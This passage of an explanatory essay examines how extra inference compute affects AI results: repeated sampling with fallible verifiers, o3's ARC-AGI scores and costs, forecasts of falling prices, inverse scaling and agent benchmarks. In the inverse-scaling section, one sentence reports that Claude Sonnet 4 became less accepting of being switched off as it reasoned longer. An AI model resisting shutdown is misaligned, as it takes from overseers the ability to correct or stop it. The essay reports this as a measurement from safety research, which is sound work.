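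The evidence isn't conclusive. A 12-point gain on the AIME is fewer than four problems out of 30, and o1-preview isn't the model in the panel. Voting is also a crude way to choose an answer, as the scoring function's better result shows. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to recognise its mistakes and try another approach when the current one fails, so it may well make repeated attempts inside a single chain of thought. If so, o1's advantage would lie partly in judging its own attempts, which is the step where Llama's voting failed.

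Results from a programming contest show how much selection matters. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem. The model generated many candidates and scored 213 points when it chose 50 using tests and a scoring function, compared with an average of 156 when it submitted 50 at random. When it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the contest's grader served as a perfect verifier, and the model scored 362 without any selection, which is above the gold-medal threshold.

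Long reasoning can also be combined with repeated sampling. For example, OpenAI's next model, o3, used 1,024 samples per task in its most expensive run on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A separate dispute is whether RL-trained models still beat their base models when both get many attempts.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

In most practical work, answers can be checked, but only imperfectly. For example, a wrong program may pass a programmer's tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) study such false positives in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws". They had models write short programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, until one passed the original tests. They then used much larger test suites to check whether the passing programs were correct.

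More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program for a given task any more likely to be right. Iyengar gives a formula for this. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then passes with probability s = t·p + f·(1 − p). If the user submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is correct after k attempts is

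success = (t·p/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^k)

As k grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays fixed, so the ceiling is t·p/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Stroebl and colleagues supply realistic numbers for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks are easy for the model and 42% are hard. It gets the easy ones right 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, the formula gives 56% success with one attempt, 71% with ten, and never more than 72%. Coverage would be 90% at ten attempts and keep rising towards 100%, so a chart of coverage would show steady progress long after extra attempts had stopped helping the user.

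The ceiling is lower for weaker models because a larger share of their programs that pass the tests are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited compute. A cheap model with many attempts may therefore not be able to replace an expensive one, although the DeepSeek results show that it sometimes can when reliable tests are available.

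False positives matter even more if a hidden bug does harm. Suppose a bug does as much harm as a correct program does good. With the numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, the best policy is then to stop after two attempts, even if compute is free. After two failed attempts, a task is about 97% likely to be hard, and on hard tasks 63% of the programs that pass are wrong. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the harm from a bug was set at four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, false positives increased more slowly, and more attempts were worthwhile when bugs did little harm.

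These results cover short coding tasks with tests written by people, and Stroebl and colleagues explicitly exclude the training methods behind o1. The results also don't rule out brute force where verification is reliable. A proof checker doesn't accept false proofs, so the same ceiling doesn't apply to repeated attempts at formal mathematics.

The SWE-bench Lite result is less clear-cut because the same tests are used to choose among the 250 attempts and to judge whether the issue is solved, so a developer without such tests shouldn't expect 56%. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the issues had test suites that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. This gives wrong programs extra chances to pass, though the results were similar without those issues. They found the opposite error in CodeContests, where 35 of the 122 problems with known correct Python solutions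 had at least one such solution that failed the tests.

Iyengar's work supports the existence of a ceiling and clarifies when it matters. The loss from false positives is at most the number of attempts times the average rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. If that rate is 0.1%, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point, but at 1,000 attempts the bound reaches 100 points and no longer limits the loss. Iyengar also confirms, on three coding benchmarks, that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass. This and the finding that weaker models have lower ceilings can both be true, because stronger models write fewer wrong programs.

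Adding more verifiers has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers in Iyengar's data fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks lowered the attainable accuracy on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More careful combinations can do better. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites work in which combining several weak verifiers closed part of the gap between generating a correct answer and identifying it.

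## o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles: the score, the bill and the forecast

OpenAI's next reasoning model after o1, called o3, combined long chains of thought with repeated attempts, on a scale that Ord (2025) called "preposterous". In December 2024, three months after the o1 announcement, ARC Prize tested an early version, which it now calls o3-preview, on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The published results include the number of attempts, the number of tokens and an estimated cost, none of which were in the o1 chart.

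Each puzzle shows typically three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that every puzzle has its own rule, and that solving it takes only basic ideas, such as objects and simple arithmetic, that children typically acquire before the age of four. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Language models had made little progress, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

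### Six attempts and 1,024 attempts

The main test used 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to AI companies' servers to test their models. OpenAI asked for two runs, one with six samples per puzzle and one with 1,024.

| | Six samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per sample | about 55,800 | about 55,700 |
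| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

ARC Prize puts the second run at 172 times the compute of the first. Since log10(172) is about 2.24, the slope is

(87.5 − 75.7)/2.24 ≈ 5.3 points per decade

compared with about 30 on the o1 panel.

Some of that difference arises because both scores lie towards the flat top of the S-curve, which the odds scale allows for. The odds of a correct answer rose from 3.1 to 7.0, which gives an exponent of about 0.16. That is far below the o1 panel's 0.6 and close to what o1 gained from choosing among repeated answers. o3-preview's second run was also repeated sampling. Going by the token counts, each attempt was equally long in both runs, so all the extra compute went into making about 170 times as many attempts. The slope of 5 points per decade therefore measures what repetition added to a model that already scored 76%, and is almost no evidence of how much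 o3 would gain from thinking longer.

At ARC Prize's current prices, the first run cost about $35 per puzzle solved. The second run cost $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Ord calculates that the model generated about 43 million words per puzzle in the second run, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. His ten-year-old child solves these puzzles in about four minutes each.

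### One token count, three prices

After these runs, ARC Prize began requiring efficiency to be reported with every score, on the grounds that a score now depends on the inference budget. It chose cost as its first measure of efficiency, but OpenAI had no price for o3 in December 2024, and ARC Prize has since priced the same tokens three times.

| Basis of the price | Per million tokens | Per puzzle, six samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
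|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,400 |
| Price of o1-pro, March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| Price of o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |

The current figures use a rate of $80 per million tokens, so 33.5 million tokens cost $2,680 and 5.7 billion cost $456,000. Dividing by 100 puzzles gives $26.80 and $4,560 per puzzle. (ARC Prize's table rounds the smaller figure down to $26.) The older rates in the table are the older dollar figures divided by the token counts.

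When Ord first complained about the cost, many people told him that the price would soon come down. When he checked in April 2025, the estimated price had gone up tenfold. ARC Prize had noticed that its estimate was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model, and had switched to o1-pro's price until it could learn the true one. The December revision undid nearly all of that increase, again without anyone changing the model or rerunning the test.

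A tenfold increase in the price per token reversed Ord's judgement of o3-preview. In January 2025 he thought it had probably broken the trend of the o1 models, but in April, using the higher price, he found it "barely above" that trend. At $80 per million tokens, it is again close to where he first placed it. Price also affected which runs qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. The 75.7% run took first place there, but it would have cost $20,100 at o1-pro's price.

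None of this affects the slope within one model as long as the same price applies to both ends. ARC Prize's table mixes two prices. On the 400 public puzzles, o3-preview scored 82.8% with six samples and 91.5% with 1,024, at listed costs of $167 and $1,900 per puzzle. The first cost still fits o1-pro's price, while the second fits o3-pro's. The slope calculated from these costs is about 8 points per tenfold increase, compared with 4.5 when calculated from tokens.

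Token counts are therefore the better measure for comparing runs of the same model. They don't work for comparing different models, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. For that comparison, outsiders often have only list prices, which include whatever profit the seller wants to make. A twofold or threefold difference in cost is therefore weak evidence that one model is more efficient than another, and the o3-preview case suggests caution even about a tenfold difference when the price is an estimate.

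### What o3 added to o1

In the headline comparison of December 2024, o3-preview scored 87.5% and the best o1 result on the chart was 32%. Ord objected in his Forethought essay that nobody had tested the two at the same cost. The cheaper o3-preview run used more than ten times the compute of o1's low setting, and the expensive one used more than a thousand times. With that much compute, o1 would have scored higher, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. Ord thought o3-preview probably gave better performance for the money, but he considered the evidence weak. He presumed that OpenAI had an internal chart showing the models over overlapping ranges of compute, which would make them much easier to compare.

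He also objected that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles, which it hadn't done for the o1 models. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the training included 75% of the public training set. Those puzzles are meant for training, so using them broke no rule. But ARC Prize couldn't measure how much this training added to the gap between o3-preview and the o1 models, because it had no version of o3-preview that lacked it.

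ARC Prize drew a much more favourable conclusion from the same facts. It wrote that the scores "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute to the benchmark" and that no amount of compute would have got such results from GPT-4. It called o3-preview a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks.

The six-sample run supports ARC Prize's view. Six attempts is hardly brute force, and a few retries can't explain a rise from 5% to 76% in the year's best score from an OpenAI model. It is less clear that the puzzles required a breakthrough, since ARC Prize mentions in the same post that simple enumeration of candidate programs had scored up to 50% years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries scored 81% on its private puzzles. Ord's criticism is strongest against the 1,024-sample run, which produced the more famous score but adds little to the case for a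 breakthrough.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and it scored well below o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at the low effort setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize declined to score it because answers to easier puzzles tend to come back first. OpenAI confirmed that the public release was a different model from o3-preview. It had less test-time compute and no direct training on ARC puzzles, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat. Because these changes came together, the drop from 76% to 53% can't be attributed to any one of them.

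The release still counters part of Ord's objection. A model without direct ARC training beat the best o1 score by 21 points, so training on the puzzles can't fully explain o3's lead. The release also gives a slope that doesn't come from counting more attempts. Moving from low to medium effort roughly doubled the cost on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, from $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle. If costs on ARC-AGI-1 rose in the same proportion, the 12-point gain there corresponds to about 38 points per tenfold increase in cost, which is similar to the slope in the o1 panel and seven times the slope between the two o3-preview runs. The estimate is rough, partly because o3 at medium effort returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize marked wrong.

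### Five years or fourteen months

Ord's January 2025 essay contains a forecast that events have since tested. He started from a cost of about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3, a gap of a thousand times. Estimates from Epoch AI suggested that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that compute itself became about 1.4 times cheaper. Together that makes roughly a fourfold fall per year, and

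log(1,000)/log(4) ≈ 5 years

So OpenAI had given a glimpse of what the same money might buy in 2030. Ord listed several reasons to doubt this, including that Epoch's figures came from training and might not hold for inference. His best guess was that AI would beat o3-preview's 88% at human-level cost in less than six years, though he was confident it would take years. ARC Prize had not said how many years it would take, but had advised people to plan for AI that could compete with human workers on price "within a fairly short timeline".

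| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44 (estimate) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The figures for the last two models come from ARC Prize's announcements. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the GPT-5.2 Pro announcement, where ARC Prize calls the change a 390-fold improvement in one year. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a news article that cites ARC Prize's leaderboard, gives the same score for that model and a cost one cent higher, and also gives the estimate for Deep Think. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz includes the announcement for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

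GPT-5.2 Pro still cost two to four times as much as a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between a sixth and a tenth as much as a person, and scored ten points higher than o3-preview. The thousandfold gap between o3-preview's cost and a person's had closed about fourteen months after the o3-preview test. A fourfold yearly decline would have brought the price down to only about $900 by then. "Less than six years" was literally correct, but the five-year calculation gave a time more than four times too long and a price at fourteen months well over a thousand times too high.

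Much of the error arises because Ord started from the flattest part of o3-preview's curve. There, each tenfold increase in spending added 5.3 points, so scoring ten points higher cost about 80 times as much. A new model that scores ten points higher for the same money can therefore look 80 times cheaper at the old score, even if the price of computation hasn't changed much. His forecast allowed for the curve to shift steadily to the left, but not to become steeper or level off at a higher score.

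The fall in price is smaller when measured from o3-preview's cheaper run. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49 per puzzle. o3-preview had reached practically the same score for $26.80 eleven months earlier, so the price fell about 54-fold, while Ord's rate predicts less than fourfold. (The *Addendum* compares Gemini with the superseded price of $200, which would make the fall 400-fold.) This comparison is more cautious because it uses equal scores and avoids the flattest part of the curve, but the price still fell far faster than forecast.

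His complaint about the original excitement holds up better. Readers who took OpenAI's December 2024 chart to mean that AI could now solve these puzzles routinely had to wait a little over a year for the price to fall. The o3 that went on sale four months after the chart scored at most 53% in its complete runs.

### Cheaper reasoning or familiar puzzles

A price that falls this fast on one benchmark might reflect better training for that benchmark rather than cheaper reasoning. ARC Prize's founders suspect some of both. Chollet and colleagues describe a new kind of overfitting, in which a model hasn't trained on the hidden test puzzles but does better on them because it has trained on many similar public ones. They say this is happening on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "accidentally or intentionally", and admit they can't measure how much it raises scores.

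Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends each puzzle to a model as a grid of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses when it displays the puzzles to people. It could only have learned that from ARC material in its training data, though knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't help anyone find a puzzle's rule.

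Exposure to ARC puzzles can explain the price fall only if the later models had more of it than o3-preview, which OpenAI had trained directly on the puzzles. The later models probably did have more material to learn from, including the many solutions and synthetic puzzles that competitors had produced by then, but that is a difference of degree.

ARC-AGI-2 offers a partial check, since ARC Prize introduced it in March 2025, after the o3-preview test. The released o3 scored 2.9% on it for $2.52 per puzzle. By December, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle, and two months later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% for $0.96. The puzzles were new when o3 was tested on them, but their format wasn't, and developers had reason to target them. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*,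 Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, reported 75% with GPT-5.2, but an observer objected that its method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real work.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder check because it replaces the grid puzzles of the earlier versions with turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The test conditions partly explain the low score. OpenAI claimed a much better result with other settings, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interprets Chollet's reply as conceding that ARC Prize's setup had put the model at a disadvantage. Chollet accepts that companies may use different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and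 the cost are clearly reported".

By September GPT-6 Astra had practically solved the games too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% for about $19,000. The test set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so each game cost about $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted and another $5 for each one completed. Astra's first near-perfect result on the new format therefore cost around 19 times as much as a person. On the old format, o3-preview had also cost more than a person, by a far larger factor.

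Ord's forecast was about the price of a particular score on ARC-AGI-1, so it failed regardless of why the price fell. But the fall from $4,560 to $0.52 overstates how fast reasoning in general gets cheaper, because of the flat starting point and because the puzzles had become familiar. The 54-fold fall at 75% removes only the first problem. ARC-AGI-1 can't provide much more evidence in any case. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in ARC Prize's table for June to November 2026 all score 98.5%, so they can be compared only on cost.

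### One model at several effort settings

Many recent models let users choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, so ARC Prize can now draw the curve Ord wanted, which plots the same model at several levels of spending. ARC Prize connects each model's points with a line on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* and notes that the lines typically level off as thinking time increases.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is on the level part of the curve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both the High and Max effort settings. On ARC-AGI-2, going from High to Max raised the score from 88.3% to 90.4%. Of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Max solved several that High missed, but missed three that High solved.

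The lines flatten partly because models waste tokens on easy puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved with 138,000, about 1,400 times as many.

On the lower part of the curve, extra spending still raises scores considerably. Poetiq's software, which has a model propose solutions and then refine them, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% while increasing the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. That is about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% for less than a dollar per puzzle, so the extra spending was a poor bargain for anyone who could wait.

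GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have a shape that a reader would not expect from the o1 chart. ARC Prize tested the model at six effort settings with two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and tracks its notes. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

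| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

From medium effort upwards, each increase in effort raised the score and lowered the cost in the Standard harness. With the Adapter, each increase lowered the cost but barely changed the score. Cost probably fell because each move costs money, and a model that thinks more about each move can finish the game in fewer moves, using less inference compute overall. On a chart of score against cost, the Standard line from medium to max would run up and to the left.

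Astra's results in the Standard harness complicate the demand for comparisons at equal cost. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 59.3% at extra high effort, although both runs cost about $38,000. A critic who had tested it only at low effort would have underestimated the score it could reach for that amount.

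## Tasks on which more inference compute stops helping, hurts or keeps paying

Longer reasoning suits contest problems and grid puzzles because the question contains everything the model needs, and a wrong idea often leads to a contradiction it can detect. Many other tasks lack one of these features. Extra inference compute makes almost no difference on some of them and lowers accuracy on a few. On others, scores were still rising at the largest budgets researchers tried.

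### Longer reasoning, worse answers

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons longer. They tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

Their simplest task is a counting question with distractors. The prompt states that the model has an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, such as a statement about probabilities, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, the models got nearly every question right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of Python code.

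The reasoning transcripts suggest how this happens. The model starts on the distractor, considers the simple answer, then returns to the distractor and tries to work it into the solution. Gema and colleagues noticed that models try to use every piece of information in the prompt, and longer reasoning gives them more chances to do so. This helps in a mathematics contest, where nearly every number in the question matters.

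Familiar wording can also mislead a model. In one question, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance of containing two who share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began to apply its solution, although the answer is 1. o3's accuracy rose when added distractors disguised the paradox, which supports this explanation.

The study's most dramatic figure calls for more caution. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between the shorter and longer of five answers it gave to the same question. An answer may be long because the model has already gone wrong, and R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's longer answers were also less accurate, yet a larger imposed budget improved its results overall. Opus 4's decline on the counting task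 is better evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy, because it also appeared with imposed budgets.

Examples in the prompt can prevent some of the damage. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades largely corrected this.

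Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results therefore show that inverse scaling exists, but not that it is common. Inverse scaling matters most to people who give a model long documents or search results, which often contain irrelevant passages. It also matters to safety testers. On questions about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's rose slightly.

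### Reasoning effort in agents

An agent is a model that works in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. For four of the models, they compared high reasoning effort with low effort or none.

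In 21 of the 36 comparisons, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which counts ties as reductions. Even if all 21 were reductions, they would be weak evidence of harm. If effort made no difference, about 18 of the 36 comparisons would favour the lower setting by chance, and 21 or more would do so about one time in five. The result does show that higher effort did not reliably improve these agents.

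Individual comparisons are also noisy, because Kapoor and colleagues could mostly afford only single runs. One coding benchmark had only 50 tasks, so each task was worth two percentage points. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant just 4,096 reasoning tokens, or about 3,000 words, so the study provides little evidence about large budgets.

Spending more in other ways also often raised scores only slightly. On a science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. On a web-navigation benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their scores were within two points of each other. The most expensive model tested was among the best-value choices on only one of the nine benchmarks.

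One reason extra thought might not help is that agents run into obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In three of the benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks had at least one such obstacle in the agents' logs. Agents that checked their own work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, though work that is going well may also be easier to check.

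### Three reasons for a flat curve

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 study by AISI staff, gave agents much larger token budgets. Its main experiment tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it received feedback on whether each one was right.

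The table compares each benchmark's usual budget, or the top of its usual range, with the largest budget tested. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase between the two.

| Benchmark | Tokens per run | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
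| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

All of these slopes are well below the 30 points per tenfold increase on the o1 panel. TerminalBench's raw gain is about as small as SWE-Bench Pro's, but its budget grew by less than half, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. The gain on FrontierMath varied widely between models and was measured on only 12 problems.

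A curve can flatten because the benchmark has a ceiling, as with the ten models that all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Test designers sometimes limit the number of tokens a model can use to avoid this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without a token cap, success rates on AISI's computer security tasks would be too high to reliably estimate models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete.

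The curve may instead flatten because the model has reached its limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving on the same problems with the same budgets. The benchmark had room for higher scores that the older models couldn't reach.

A run may also end before it uses its full token budget. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, among runs in which the model was told whether its answers were right, 68.7% succeeded, 31.0% ended in repetition, and 0.3% used all 30 million tokens. A higher limit could have helped at most 0.3% of those runs. On TerminalBench, 13.2% of runs with this feedback reached the limit, which is consistent with the rising curve on that benchmark.

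Restarting a task from scratch can show whether the model was capable of a better answer. The researchers compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On HealthBench, the flattest benchmark in the table, this raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. So the models could give better answers than they found in one long run, although a user would still have to pick out the best of the ten. On SWE-Bench Pro, the rate rose only from 67% to 70%. The models were probably close to their limit there, unless faulty tests made a score of 100% impossible.

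On FrontierMath, the result was the opposite for three of the newest models, which solved more problems with one long run than with ten shorter ones. This is further evidence that long reasoning can solve more than repeated attempts, especially since the best of the ten answers was always chosen. But the comparison used only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by about eight percentage points.

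Some of the gains in the table depend on help that users rarely have. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates what users would gain, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was correct.

That scoring rule also means the curves can never fall, so the study couldn't have detected inverse scaling in the final answers. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored runs without feedback on their first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. This is close to what Gema and colleagues described, so the 2026 study doesn't overturn their finding.

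Two results count against reading the 2025 leaderboard as evidence that agents can't use more compute. TerminalBench scores kept rising at budgets thousands of times larger than 4,096 tokens, though those budgets cover all the tokens in a run, not just reasoning. In ARC Prize's September tests, GPT-6 Astra's Standard-harness scores also rose with every step in effort above low. But McFadyen and colleagues kept reasoning effort high throughout, so they didn't repeat the comparison Kapoor and colleagues made.

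### Curves that kept rising to 100 million tokens

Outside mathematics, the clearest straight lines on log-scale charts come from long simulated cyberattacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

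AISI found the same shape in related tests, but cautions that the samples, though large enough to show the effect, were too small to measure success rates precisely.

Later results qualify the claim that there is no plateau. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. By June, McFadyen and colleagues had found that a newer version levelled off before that limit, with a high but incomplete score on a 32-step exercise. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, while the other three models were still improving. These curves come from five runs per model on that one exercise.

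Averages can also hide tasks that models fail below a minimum token budget. In a set of shorter security tasks, AISI found that about 8% were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million.

### Paying for rare successes

A low score on open problems in mathematics can still be worth a lot of money. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 65 of the most interesting unsolved ones into 68 conjectures for AI models to prove or disprove in Lean. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

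GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models settled none, despite a combined budget of about $80,000. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
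| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find the smallest range that can hold n whole numbers if every selection of them must have a different sum. Powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) satisfy the condition, and Erdős conjectured that no set could reduce their range by more than a constant factor. Astra showed that the range can be reduced by any factor if n is large enough.

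The costs in the table leave out failed attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about an earlier result, said to have cost $2,000, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He added that the price should also include part of the cost of developing the model. Adamczewski and Bloom include the failures by dividing $300 by a success rate of 3%, which gives about $10,000 per solution.

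The actual bill was larger because the researchers' software used a cheaper model's prices, as OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, and the whole run cost about $37,000. The extra spending also produced a disproof of problem 1 for $405, which doesn't count towards the official score. Including the disproof, the run produced three solutions at about $12,000 each. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the remaining $183,000 or so produced two new solutions, at more than $90,000 each.

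Six times the spending raised the score by only 3 percentage points, from 4.4% to 7.4%. That is about 4 points per tenfold increase, even less than o3-preview gained from its 1,024 samples. This is a rough measure because the attempts differed in both budget and settings.

A buyer who wants a theorem should compare the cost of the next solution with what it is worth:

| Value of one solution | First $37,000 (three solutions) | Next $183,000 (two more solutions) |
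|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | loses $22,000 | loses $173,000 |
| $50,000 | gains $113,000 | loses $83,000 |
| $200,000 | gains $563,000 | gains $217,000 |

The threshold argument for inference scaling is that an answer has no value below some level of quality but may be worth far more than the compute above it. This answers Ord's complaint about exponential costs only where a single success is valuable enough. Even if each theorem were worth $50,000, the second round of spending would have been a waste.

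It also depends on being able to recognise a success, which Lean makes easy. Without such a checker, a mathematician would have to read 68 confidently written papers to find the two or three that were right, and the reading could cost more than producing the papers.

Formalising a proof can itself take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra may therefore have failed on some problems because it couldn't formalise a sound idea within the budget.

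More attempts by the same model might achieve little. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but all 172 of its attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. If those attempts are typical, the average chance of success on that group is probably below 2% per attempt, so the expected cost of the next solution is above $30,000.

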